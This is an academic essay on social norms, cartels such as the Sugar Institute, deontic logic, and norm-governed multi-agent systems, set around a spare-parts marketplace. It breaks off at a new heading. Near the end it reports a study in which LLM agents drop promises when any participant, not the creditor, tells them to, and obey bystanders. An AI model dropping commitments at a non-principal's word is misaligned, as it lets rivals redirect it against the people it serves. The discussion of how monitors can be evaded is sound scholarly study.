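In *Book Review* (2014), the philosopher David Henderson describes the four's case against defining norms by preferences. They imagine a people, the Philanthropians, who all judge that everyone must give half their income to feed the poor, and who disapprove of anyone who gives less. But the Philanthropians would rather buy luxuries, whatever anyone else does. The four say that these people have a norm of giving, even though they lack the conditional preference that Bicchieri requires. Henderson finds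 the psychology hard to believe, because people who disapprove of stinginess presumably care a little about what others do with their money. But it is easy to imagine a less extreme case, such as a dealer who thinks price-fixing is wrong and resents others who do it, but joins in whenever it pays.

The four also claim that the main function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. Henderson compares this to saying that the function of automobiles is automotive transportation. Gaus worries instead that some of the attitudes on their list have little to do with accountability. He disapproves of eating sushi, for example, but does not hold anyone to account for it.

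A model of this account would store what each agent disapproves of and what it believes about the others' disapproval. It would also have to check that these beliefs are true, since the definition requires knowledge, but the operator of an open system has no way to do that. The open expressions that create Gilbert's joint commitments would be much easier to record.

### Ranchers, diamond dealers and shared pastures

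In the early 1980s, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, about what happens when cattle stray onto someone else's land. The economist Ronald Coase had used straying cattle to illustrate how neighbours could bargain from whatever legal rights they had. Shasta County was a good place to check whether neighbours do this, because the law varied within it. A cattle owner was liable for damage in "closed range" areas even if he had been careful, but was usually not liable in "open range" areas.

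Ellickson reported in *Order Without Law* (1991) that this difference hardly affected how neighbours settled their disputes. In both kinds of area, people thought that owners should answer for their animals. Someone who found a stray would ring the owner, who would apologise and fetch it. People put up with minor damage and expected the same patience in return. If an owner didn't seem to care, they gossiped about him, and if that failed they might threaten to harm the animals. They very rarely sued. Many were also mistaken about what the law said, so the written law can hardly have held the norm in place.

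Lisa Bernstein, also a legal scholar, studied diamond traders in New York in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). The Diamond Dealers Club had about 2,000 members, who often traded on credit and closed deals by word of mouth. Once both sides had said "mazel and broche" (luck and blessing), neither could back out. Members had to bring their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who were dealers and relied heavily on trade custom. If a member failed to pay an award, the club could post his picture in diamond exchanges around the world. The spoken formula fits Gilbert's account very well, since both sides use it to openly express readiness and create a commitment that neither can cancel alone.

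The club also had written by-laws, so its members did not rely on practice alone. They were scrupulous with one another, but their norms did little for the people who bought engagement rings. Many of the stones they traded came from the De Beers cartel, whose selling organisation then controlled most of the world's supply of rough diamonds and kept prices up.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation water, some of them successfully for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. In the Japanese village of Hirano, guards could demand cash and saké from anyone they caught breaking the rules of the commons. The long-lasting arrangements had several principles in common: it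 was clear who could use the resource, the users had a say in the rules and kept watch on one another, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Ostrom chose her cases partly for their success, but Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found her principles well supported.

The ranchers and villagers had advantages that online sellers lack. They lived near one another for decades and had many kinds of dealings. A rancher whose cow strayed this year might find someone else's cow in his garden the next. The two sellers of the door seal have never met, and neither buys door seals from the other.

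These studies also cannot show which of the three accounts is right. In Shasta County people looked after their cattle, expected their neighbours to do so, disapproved of those who didn't, and knew that everyone felt the same. To find out which of these factors matters, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed.

### Experiments on punishment and expectations

In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether 240 students would pay to punish others. In each round, each member of a four-person group received 20 money units and chose how much to put into a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each member, so it returned 1.6 units to the group but left the contributor 0.6 units worse off. In half of the rounds, the students could then punish one another, spending one unit for every three they took away.

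Without punishment, contributions fell, and by the last round more than half of the students gave nothing. Contributions rose with punishment, and more than three-quarters of the students gave at least 15 units in the last round. About 84 per cent punished someone at least once, though they had nothing to gain by it because nobody met the same person twice.

This agrees with the broader psychological evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, people typically become motivated to enforce the norms they adopt, and punishment and blame help keep those norms stable. The experiment doesn't show that the students had a norm in mind, however, since they might simply have been angry at losing money to free riders.

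*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) reports a similar game that Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In some places, people often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. This was rare in Boston, where contributions averaged 18 units out of 20 when punishment was available, and common in Athens, where they averaged 5.7. The researchers found more of it in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and weaker rule of law. Some of it was probably revenge by people who had been punished earlier.

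A record of who punished whom is not enough on its own to establish what a group's norm is, or whether it has one.

Bicchieri and the economist Erte Xiao separated the two kinds of expectation in *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009). Participants decided how to divide a sum of money with a stranger who had no say. Before choosing, some learned what people in an earlier session had done, and some learned what those people thought one should do. In groups where the two messages conflicted, participants' choices followed what they expected others to do, and what they thought others approved of made no significant difference.

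This supports Bicchieri's claim that people follow norms conditionally. It is not evidence against Brennan et al., whose definition does not require compliance. If the result carries over to markets, good evidence that most dealers don't fix prices would deter price-fixing more than a notice that most dealers disapprove of it. News of a large cartel might even encourage other dealers to fix prices. But the participants were strangers dividing small sums, and dealers who have known one another for years may care more about approval.

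### A cartel held together by rules and meetings

In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all of the cane-sugar refining capacity in the United States formed a trade association called the Sugar Institute. According to Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, its Code of Ethics set rules of trade that made price cuts easier to detect, but the Institute never fixed prices or set quotas for production or sales. Refiners had to report every sale of water-damaged sugar, for instance, because otherwise they could sell good sugar to a favourite customer and invoice it as damaged. The Institute also banned quantity discounts. The refiners' margin over their costs averaged about 3 per cent of the price in the three years before 1928, and was over 7 per cent in both 1928 and 1929.

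Louis Placé, a vice-president of the McCahan refinery in Philadelphia, went to the refiners' weekly meetings and wrote over 500 pages of notes for a handful of colleagues, covering January 1929 to mid-1930. According to the notes, the refiners spent a lot of time deciding what their own rules meant. They decided, for example, that a refiner could entertain a broker, and that a 30-day contract ended on the thirtieth day rather than on the same date in the next month. When American, the largest refiner, accused its rival Federal of secretly cutting prices by loading barges free of charge, the refiners argued over whether "free on board" meant that the sugar had to be on the barge or only within reach of its tackle.

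The refiners later told a court that their Code could not be "self-operative". The Institute's lawyer compared its rulings on the Code to judges' interpretations of statutes. The refiners had encountered Wittgenstein's regress and dealt with it as Brandom and Rouse would expect, by settling cases among themselves.

The refiners seldom answered cheating with a harsh punishment such as a price war, although economic theories of collusion usually assume that a cartel punishes any cheating this way. Typically the accused firm confessed, made an excuse or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If a firm broke a rule openly or kept breaking it, the others did the same. When one lowered its rail charges to the cheaper barge rate, for example, the others matched it.

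They also wanted proof. An investigator once produced an invoice that seemed to show the refiner Godchaux selling to a broker who was off limits. Placé was sure the sugar would end up with that broker, but he could see the invoice was only a bookkeeping entry, and the Institute told all the refiners there had been a mistake. Another time, Godchaux secretly retaliated against a firm that was breaking the storage rules. The others said it had "no right" to do this, because members had to meet such competition openly.

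This case has features that fit all three accounts. When the Savannah refinery wanted to resign so that it could fight a Cuban competitor, the members voted to let one another compete with that firm, as long as they announced where. This resembles parties releasing one another from a joint commitment. Another refiner, Colonial, would enforce its delivery dates only if two others enforced theirs, as one would expect from Bicchieri's conditional preferences. The refiners also called violations "unethical", though it is hard to know how sincerely. When a member admitted at one meeting to selling to a forbidden customer, a representative of the National refinery leapt up and said he refused to belong to an organisation whose members brazenly admitted such things. He then exchanged glances with his colleague and calmed down, and Placé concluded that National had been doing the same.

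Self-interest could explain much of this without norms. The refiners wanted higher profits, and talking may have been cheaper than fighting. The brokers who sold their sugar worked on commission, and it would have been hard to switch them between obeying the rules and waging a price war. Harsh punishment also remained possible. In Texas, where cheating was widespread, one refiner threatened to ask for the whole Code to be suspended there. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why members took the trouble to clear a firm that Placé thought was guilty, or why they criticised a firm for retaliating in the wrong way. One would expect these responses from a group with a norm.

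A single cartel might be unusual, and few leave notes like Placé's. Communication matters in other cartels too, and Levenstein and Suslow have examined its role in a sample of contemporary international ones. In a wider survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), they found that cartels are more likely to survive if they have an organisation that can adjust the agreement when conditions change, as the Sugar Institute did at its weekly meetings.

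### Who keeps up a norm against collusion?

The refiners' case suggests an argument that is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that norms rest on a community's practice:

1. If the members of a group hold one another to a standard, the group has a norm.
2. The refiners held one another to rules that kept prices up.
3. So the refiners had a norm, and by that norm a secret discount was wrong.
4. Collusion benefits sellers at the expense of buyers, so sellers' dealings with one another give them no reason to treat it as wrong.
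5. So a norm against collusion depends on a wider community that includes buyers.

Brennan and the other three accept that a norm can be "simply awful". Someone could reject the first step by reserving the word "norm" for standards that deserve respect, but we would then need another word for whatever the refiners had.

The second step holds for the refiners, who met every week, but not for every seller who charges high prices. If two pricing programs gradually raise their prices together and nobody ever complains about a price cut, there is no cartel norm. There is also no insider who might object, so buyers are no better off.

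The fourth step is the weakest. A seller may think collusion wrong because of how she was brought up. Sellers are also buyers, so a dealer in spare parts, who pays for cardboard and delivery, would suffer if those suppliers colluded. This gives dealers some reason to support a general norm against collusion, a little like the reason ranchers have, since they might one day find a stray cow in their own garden. But dealers would still be tempted to make an exception for the door seals they sell. Sellers alone could therefore keep up such a norm, but I would not expect it to last.

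Complaints have to come mainly from buyers, because sellers outside the cartel gain from its high prices and are unlikely to complain either. Imported refined sugar, for example, rose from about half a per cent of American consumption in the mid-1920s to almost 15 per cent by 1933.

On Gilbert's account, buyers have the standing to make it only if they and the sellers share a joint commitment, and a refiner could deny ever having joined one, as Valentini does in the queue example. Valentini's own account suits the buyers better, since under it people should respect norms that they did not help to create. The refiners might demand the same respect for their Code, but her principle covers only morally permissible commitments, so whether it covers the Code depends on how the Code affected buyers.

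The sugar buyers were not at the meetings, but they could take their business elsewhere. Coca-Cola switched entirely to foreign suppliers, and the grocery chain A&P threatened to start refining sugar itself. Neither response required anyone to think the refiners had done wrong. The Department of Justice had looked over the original Code before the Institute adopted it, and later prosecuted the refiners. In 1936, more than eight years after the Institute began, the Supreme Court outlawed most of its practices.

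The law did restrain the refiners in the meantime. They put off one change to their pricing system for over a year because they feared prosecution, and their lawyer would not let them discuss production quotas in any useful detail. Placé's notes show them treating competition law as a danger to avoid. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, the law was a norm for the refiners but not by them.

The operator of the spare-parts marketplace might try to learn the site's norms by recording which acts the dealers criticise and punish. If the dealers are colluding, the record will wrongly show price cuts as violations. To avoid this, the operator has to decide whose complaints count and give buyers a way to make theirs.

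## Logics of obligation and rule-governed agent systems

Suppose the operator has heard from buyers as well as dealers and decided that sellers on the site must not agree on prices. This norm must be written so that a program can draw conclusions from it, even after two sellers have broken it. Logicians have worked on such reasoning since at least 1951, when the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as a field. Computer scientists borrowed much of their work when they began to build agents that follow norms.

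### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system adds a single operator to ordinary logic. If p is a statement, Op means that p is obligatory. With ¬ for "not", the other two notions follow by definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains:

- p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: Fp = O¬p
- p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: Pp = ¬O¬p

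Two axioms do most of the work (→ means "if … then"):

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first half is too, then so is its second half.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Obligations do not conflict.

Logicians usually explain these axioms with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. A world is acceptable if everyone in it does what the norms require. Op is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. Axiom D follows from the assumption that there is at least one acceptable world, because a statement and its negation can't both hold in that world.

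By these definitions, anything not forbidden is permitted. If the dealers are still arguing over whether an agent may match a rival's price automatically, matching already counts as permitted. Real normative systems can have gaps, where nobody has ruled either way, and standard deontic logic cannot represent them.

### Chisholm's paradox in the marketplace

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. Standard deontic logic cannot represent this ordinary situation.

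The same thing happens with the two sellers. Let a stand for "the sellers agree on prices" and c for "the sellers file a confession with the operator":

1. The sellers ought not to agree on prices: O¬a
2. It ought to be that if they do not agree, they file no confession: O(¬a → ¬c)
3. If they agree, they ought to file a confession: a → Oc
4. They agree: a

All four statements could be true together. But in standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

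5. O(¬a → ¬c) → (O¬a → O¬c), by axiom K
6. O¬a → O¬c, from 2 and 5
7. O¬c, from 1 and 6
8. Oc, from 3 and 4
9. Oc → ¬O¬c, by axiom D
10. ¬O¬c, from 8 and 9

Line 10 contradicts line 7. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could reach any verdict about the sellers.

Statements 2 and 3 put the O in different places, but giving them the same form doesn't solve the problem, because one of them would then follow from another statement. In English, neither follows from the others. If statement 3 becomes O(a → c), it follows from statement 1, because no acceptable world contains an agreement, so "if they agree, they confess" is trivially true in all of them. "If they agree, they throw a party" would be obligatory for the same reason. If statement 2 becomes ¬a → O¬c, it follows from statement 4, because this logic counts a conditional as true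 whenever its first half is false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* considers giving up axiom D, which some philosophers reject anyway because they believe in real moral dilemmas. Without the axiom, the sellers would still have a duty to confess and a duty not to, and in such systems a single conflict makes everything obligatory. They would also have a duty both to stay out of the agreement and to confess to it, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

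Statement 3 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which applies only after someone has broken another norm. Designers who want a marketplace to have refunds, penalties or apologies need many norms like this, so they can't avoid the problem by leaving them out.

### Ways to repair the logic

One repair treats conditional obligation as a basic notion, written O(c | a) and read as "given a, c is obligatory". O(c | a) is true if c holds in the best worlds where a holds. Suppose the best worlds have no agreement and no confession, the next best have an agreement and a confession, and worlds with an unconfessed agreement are worse still. Then the sellers ought not to agree, ought not to confess given that they haven't agreed, and ought to confess given that they have. These obligations are consistent with their having agreed.

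The drawback is that nothing follows about what the sellers should do now. The very best worlds still contain no confession, so Oc does not follow from O(c | a) and a. Many logicians therefore allow this inference only once a is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Before the sellers talk on Sunday night, their duty is not to agree, and once they have agreed, it is to confess.

An example by James Forrester, in which someone who is going to kill his mother ought to kill her gently, shows why this restriction makes sense. If any true condition were enough to trigger a duty, the fact that he will kill her would give him a duty to do it gently, even though he could still avoid killing her. Similarly, a seller who plans to fix prices next week would already have a duty to fix them only slightly too high.

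José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the sellers ought neither to agree nor to confess, but given what they have decided, they actually ought to confess. One objection, raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "ought" seems to mean the same thing in both cases, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

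Input/output logic makes a more radical change. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from the view that norms are neither true nor false, though people can respect them or criticise them. A seller who tells a newcomer "you mustn't agree on prices here" may be making a true report, but the operator who first lays this down is not reporting anything. So they store each norm as a pair (condition, requirement), outside the logic. The program puts the facts in, looks up which pairs they trigger, and works out what follows from the requirements. In symbols, if G is the set of norms, A the facts and Cn(A) everything that follows from A, the simplest version is:

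out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

The market norms become three pairs: (always, ¬a), (¬a, ¬c) and (a, c). If the input is a, the first and third pairs apply and the output is "no agreement, and a confession". The second pair does not apply, so the contradiction is gone, but the pragmatic oddity remains. To remove it, Makinson and van der Torre look for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. The only such set here omits the first pair, and its output is the duty to confess.

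This is sensible if the agreement is over. If the sellers are still fixing prices, the operator also wants them to stop, and dropping the first norm goes too far. Makinson and van der Torre raise this doubt themselves. Whether to drop the norm seems to depend on whether one treats the input as fixed or as something the agents could still change.

Some versions of input/output logic feed outputs back in as inputs, which assumes that people do what they ought to do. An agent that assumed this about its rivals would never prepare for a proposal to collude. In *Multiagent deontic logic and its challenges from a normative systems perspective* (2017), Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre discuss, among other challenges, how to derive obligations when agents cannot count on others to comply. Steen (2020) gives procedures for automating input/output reasoning, proves them correct and describes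 a first implementation.

Defeasible deontic logic deals with exceptions. A conclusion stands only if some applicable rule supports it and no rule for the opposite is strong enough to block it. Suppose one rule forbids sellers to discuss prices and another permits them to discuss refunds during a safety recall. If the second has priority, a program concludes that discussing refunds is forbidden, but withdraws that conclusion when it receives notice of a recall. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, list the principles that lawyers use to set such priorities: the more specific rule, the rule from the higher authority, or the later rule prevails. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo have added chains of duties, so that one rule can require the sellers not to agree on prices and, if they do, to confess.

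This lets a designer add the recall without rewriting the original rule, which helps because, as Brandom points out, nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. But someone still has to recognise the recall as an exception and write it down. Until then, the program will treat two sellers who warn each other about a dangerous part as offenders.

The last repair is to represent who does what, using logics of "seeing to it that", or stit logics. In these logics, an agent sees to it that p if the agent's choice guarantees p, whatever anyone else does. They can distinguish a duty not to bring about an agreement from a duty to ensure that there is no agreement. The second is much more demanding, since it might require one seller to stop the other from approaching third parties.

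John Horty used the example of a gamble to show that what ought to be can differ from what an agent ought to do. Someone with $5 can keep it or bet it for a chance to win another $5. The best outcome is the one where they bet and win, so by the usual definition it ought to be that they bet. But it doesn't follow that they *ought to bet*, since they might lose.

A norm against collusion between two sellers has to apply to them as a pair. Either seller can refuse a deal, so neither can guarantee an agreement alone. If the norm forbids each seller individually to see to it that they agree, neither breaks it even when they do agree.

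### What counts as an agreement, and whose it is

All of these logics assume that the sellers agreed. To specify which events count as agreeing, formal models use constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". On the spare-parts site, for example, replying "fine" to a proposed price might count as agreeing to it. The philosopher John Searle introduced the formula in 1969. According to Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, its formal study took off with a 1996 paper by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who treated X as sufficient for the institution to create a certain state of affairs.

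Such norms give people powers, which differ from permissions. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to bring up their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is still valid, though the church may punish him. Likewise, a seller may tell a pricing agent never to accept a truce. If the agent accepts one anyway, its reply may still count as the seller's agreement.

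Davide Grossi has suggested that ordinary duties are a special case of constitutive norms. On this view, "sellers ought not to agree" means that agreeing counts as a violation. The resulting formal system is tidy, but Wittgenstein's regress recurs because somebody has to apply each counts-as rule too.

Norms for groups need extra detail. "The sellers ought to file a confession" could mean that each of them must file one, or that one confession is enough for both. If nobody files, the operator also needs to know whom to fine. A usable record would therefore distinguish the group the norm addresses, the members who must act, and the members who are responsible for a failure. Andrighetto and colleagues also point out that members may follow some group norms partly to signal membership. A cartel's norm against undercutting could work this way.

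### Rules that agents can and cannot break

In the early 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that designers choose "social laws" before a system starts running. A social law is a set of constraints, each ruling out an action under certain conditions. In their main example, robots move around a grid and a traffic law keeps them from colliding. A useful law also has to leave every robot enough freedom to reach its goals, whatever the others do, and Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding one is computationally hard in general.

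*The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011) counts this among the approaches in which programmers write norms directly into an agent's decision-making. That suits a warehouse with a single owner, but not an open marketplace.

An agent that obeys a social law has no choice about doing so. By contrast, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, require that agents can decide whether to follow the system's explicitly represented norms, and that the system specifies how, and how far, agents can modify them. They rejected an earlier definition by Jones and Carmo partly because it gave agents no control over the norms.

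Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, credit Jones and Sergot with the distinction between regimentation and regulation. A bank can make it impossible for an account to go below zero, which is regimentation. It cannot stop customers from writing cheques for more than they have, so it can only regulate that behaviour.

Positive duties are especially hard to regiment. To prevent a breach of "you must confess", the operator would have to make the agent confess, but the agent decides its own actions. Even barriers can fail. A determined passenger, for example, can break through a metro station gate.

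If an agent breaks a rule, Noriega and colleagues hold the person it represents responsible, much as a business owner answers for a tax filing that an accountant prepared. An article by Davidsson and Johansson, in the special issue that Boella and colleagues introduce, similarly concludes that the more open a society of agents is, the more it has to rely on owners and designers to keep their agents' behaviour within the norms.

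### Institutions and organisations in software

Electronic institutions grew out of an attempt in the 1990s to model a Spanish fish auction. A designer divides the institution into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and specifies who may say what at each point. AMELI, a program from 2004, runs such institutions. Every agent communicates through a go-between called a governor, which passes a message on only if the scene allows it, so a bid made after the auction has closed never reaches the auctioneer.

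Other designers took human organisations as their model. In OperA, which Virginia Dignum published in 2004, an organisation has roles with objectives and norms. An agent that takes on a role signs a contract about how it will perform the role, and may negotiate the terms. In MOISE+, by Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier, the designer specifies the roles and groups, breaks the organisation's goals down into "missions", and states which missions the agents in each role may or must take on. Their example is a robot football team whose defenders and attackers have different duties.

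*The Uses of Norms*, by Singh, Arrott and colleagues, describes a design for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a real project that had a budget of $400 million over thirty years. Its users range from oceanographers with underwater vehicles to schoolteachers who want data on acidity in a nearby bay. Each participant has a software agent that tracks the norms between that participant and others. Each role has qualifications, privileges and liabilities. A doctoral committee member, for instance, has to hold a university post, may inspect the student's notebook and must attend the defence.

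These systems handle norms in quite different ways:

| System | Form of the norm | Detection of a breach | Response | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social laws | Constraints inside each agent | Unnecessary | None | The designer, before the next run |
| AMELI | Scenes and admissible messages | A governor checks each message | The governor blocks it | Mainly the designer |
| OperA | Duties of roles, plus contracts | Comparison of events with the contract | Sanctions in the contract | The designer; agents negotiate their contracts |
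| MOISE+ | Links between roles and missions | Software tracks roles, missions and goals | Blocking of some acts; agents handle the rest | The designer or, in an extension, agents with that role |
| Ocean Observatories | Relations between participants and organisations | Participants' agents follow the messages | Complaint to the organisation, then sanctions | Participants can renegotiate |

AMELI's governors would miss a price agreement if each message were admissible on its own. "I'm at £14 this week" and "thanks" are both normal things for a seller to write. The Ocean Observatories design has a better chance of catching the agreement, because another participant can complain about the exchange as a whole. But in a cartel, the participants who see the messages benefit from the agreement, so they are unlikely to complain.

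### What a monitor can see

If agents can break a norm, someone has to watch for breaches. Singh and colleagues distinguish a guard, which stops a forbidden act before it happens, from a monitor, which detects it afterwards. A monitor that observes only prices cannot distinguish a price agreement from an innocent response to higher costs, so it will either miss a cartel or flag innocent sellers.

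Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, address this limit by replacing the norm with one that the monitor can check without error, chosen to miss as few breaches of the original as possible. An operator that can read only the site's own messages might enforce "no proposals about prices in messages on this site". This is easier to enforce fairly, but sellers can get round it by phone. They might even come to see the substitute as the real norm and consider such calls acceptable.

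Monitors are also agents, and other agents can mislead them. Andrighetto and colleagues add that some agents may be able to block a sanction. They also warn that fines can increase violations by destroying people's moral reasons to comply. A dealer who once saw price-fixing as cheating might start to treat a fixed fine as a business cost.

### Who can change the norm

In most of these systems, a designer writes a rule and the software treats the stored rule as the norm. On the practice view, the stored rule is not the norm, since it stays in the database even if every dealer ignores it. Andrighetto and colleagues report a relevant distinction by Raimo Tuomela and Maj Bonnevier-Tuomela. An "r-norm" comes from an authority, or from a body authorised to act for the group, whereas an "s-norm" rests on members' mutual beliefs about how to handle a situation. These systems mostly store r-norms.

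Work on norm change narrows the gap. When a system detects that agents often break a norm, it can ask them to vote on whether to keep it. Hahn, Fley and Florian, whose paper is also in the special issue that Boella and colleagues introduce, designed an electronic marketplace where self-interested agents can set up institutions while it is running and choose the form of those institutions. Emiliano Lorini and colleagues went further and built a logic in which a norm exists only while the members of an institution accept it, just as the rules of chess depend on chess players accepting them.

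According to Broersen and colleagues, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were the first to study changes to a legal code, in 1981 and 1982. Logicians have since asked whether a well-known theory of how people revise their beliefs, which the two published with Peter Gärdenfors in 1985, also suits norms. The theory assumes that one always accepts new information, which is odd for beliefs, since the information might be wrong, but reasonable for a legislator who has just enacted a norm. An old norm that conflicts with the new one may only need to be amended, whereas a conflicting belief would have to be dropped. Repeals also differ in when they take effect. If the operator annuls the clause on prices, it is as if the clause had never applied, and sellers could ask for their fines back. If the operator only abrogates it, the clause still covers what they did before the repeal.

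The agents' power to amend norms makes such a system more like a community, but it is also risky. In a marketplace where only the sellers' agents vote, a cartel could repeal the norm against collusion, and it would then be correct to conclude in Lorini's logic that the sellers no longer had that norm. To prevent this, either the buyers need votes too or the operator has to exempt the norm from voting, which makes it a rule imposed from outside again.

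A vote also records only whether the dealers accept a sentence. It leaves out other parts of their practice, such as whether they resent a breach, which excuses they accept and when they think an accusation is unfair. Rodger Kibble's proposal to model conversations between agents with scoreboards like Brandom's comes closer to capturing a practice, as does the work on social commitments between pairs of agents.

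### Language models as translators and judges

Until recently, experts had to turn each clause into formal rules by hand. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do this for parts of an Australian code that protects telephone and internet customers. The method splits the text into small pieces, extracts a rule from each and checks the result. The best set-ups produced rules that matched the experts' versions fairly well.

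A good match shows that the model reads a clause roughly as the experts do, but the formal version can still go wrong in ways that are hard to see in the text. Suppose the marketplace has this clause: "Sellers must not agree on prices or message each other. Sellers who have agreed must message each other to cancel, and must file a confession." A translator could store the first sentence as one norm or as two, and the English doesn't settle which is right. Now suppose two sellers have agreed on prices. With one norm, the method of Makinson and van der Torre drops the whole first sentence, so the sellers must cancel and confess. With two, the method can keep the ban on messages, which leads to two incompatible answers: send no messages, or cancel and confess. Makinson and van der Torre found that the result depends on this division when they studied a rule about dogs and fences at a holiday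 cottage, and they were unsure whether it was a virtue or a vice of their logic.

An LLM agent can also read the clause in English, without a formal translation, and decide for itself. It can then consider things nobody has formalised, such as how dealers reacted to the last complaint. But its reasoning about norms may be uneven. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested mostly followed valid patterns but were inconsistent in some kinds of reasoning about obligation and permission, and had biases like those psychologists find in people. An operator also can't prove in advance what such an agent will decide, which would be possible with a small set of formal rules. For this sort of reason, *Institutional AI* keeps explicit rules outside the LLM agents, in what it calls a governance graph.

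A marketplace could use a language model to read the messages and decide whether they amount to an agreement, and a formal system to work out what the sellers must do next. The sellers would probably have few complaints about the second step, but they would argue about the first, because the model would be deciding what counts as collusion on their site.

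## Commitments between agents as the unit of a formal model

When one of the two sellers sells a door seal, the buyer has a claim against that seller. Standard deontic logic can express that the seal ought to arrive, but not who must send it or who may complain if it never comes. Some computer scientists therefore build their models from commitments that one agent owes to another. Munindar Singh, one of the designers of the Ocean Observatories system, has worked on this idea since the early 1990s.

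Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, describes a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a group and a result. The debtor owes the result to the creditor (money need not come into it), and the group they both belong to settles their disputes. In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh adds a condition that has to come true before the debtor must deliver. The seller's offer then looks like this:

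C(seller, buyer, marketplace, buyer pays £14, seal arrives by Friday)

The commitment exists whatever the seller privately intends. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to all 120 passengers, although it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. Modelling commitments rather than goals suits an open marketplace, where the operator can read the agents' messages but not their goals.

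### One sale, step by step

Singh lists six operations on commitments: create, discharge, cancel, release, delegate and assign. Suppose a buyer pays for a dishwasher seal, but the seller has run out and another dealer takes over the order (delegate). The buyer then gives the dishwasher to a neighbour, along with the right to the seal (assign). The commitment can now end in three ways: the dealer supplies the seal (discharge), the dealer revokes the commitment (cancel), or the neighbour frees the dealer from it (release).

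| Step | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The seller's agent makes the offer | The seller owes the buyer a seal if the buyer pays |
| (Payment) | The buyer pays £14 | The seller owes the buyer a seal |
| Delegate | The dealer takes over the order | The dealer owes the buyer a seal |
| Assign | The buyer transfers the order to the neighbour | The dealer owes the neighbour a seal |
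| Ending 1: discharge | The seal arrives by Friday | The dealer has kept the commitment |
| Ending 2: release | The neighbour no longer wants the seal and says so | The commitment is gone, neither kept nor broken |
| Ending 3: cancel | The dealer backs out | The commitment is gone, but the marketplace may penalise the dealer |

Payment makes the condition true, but it is not one of the six operations. If Friday then passes without a seal, a release or a cancellation, the dealer has violated the commitment.

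Only certain parties can perform each operation. The debtor can create or cancel a commitment, and the creditor or the group can release the debtor from it. In the 1999 version, the new debtor or the group delegates, so the seller cannot pass the order to a dealer who never agreed to it. The group can assign a commitment, as can the creditor if authorised. Agents can usually perform these operations by saying so, except for discharge, since a dealer who has committed to deliver a seal must actually deliver it.

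Singh thinks that autonomous agents must be free to back out of commitments, even if this may seem to make it too easy for debtors to cancel. He thinks the group should deal with the consequences. If a tsunami destroys the factory and the merchant refunds the customer, the marketplace may accept the cancellation. If the merchant cancels because the price has gone up, the marketplace can revoke the merchant's credentials or pursue fraud charges.

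The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi holds that a commitment exists only once the creditor accepts it, since otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming someone. Singh replies that the victim could release the debtor or resist in other ways. He adds that Castelfranchi's view doesn't account well for the first row of the table, where the seller is bound by the offer before the buyer has answered. Singh seems right about offers, though it is odd to describe a threat as something owed to its victim.

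Conventional software can check who is allowed to do what. An LLM agent may have to work this out from a conversation, and *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that models do so badly in chats with several participants. Smaller models kept promises even after the creditor had released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. Most of the tests used only one sample, so the exact rates may not be reliable. But if sellers' agents behave like this, a rival could get an order dropped by telling the agent to forget it.

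### Norms as commitments about commitments

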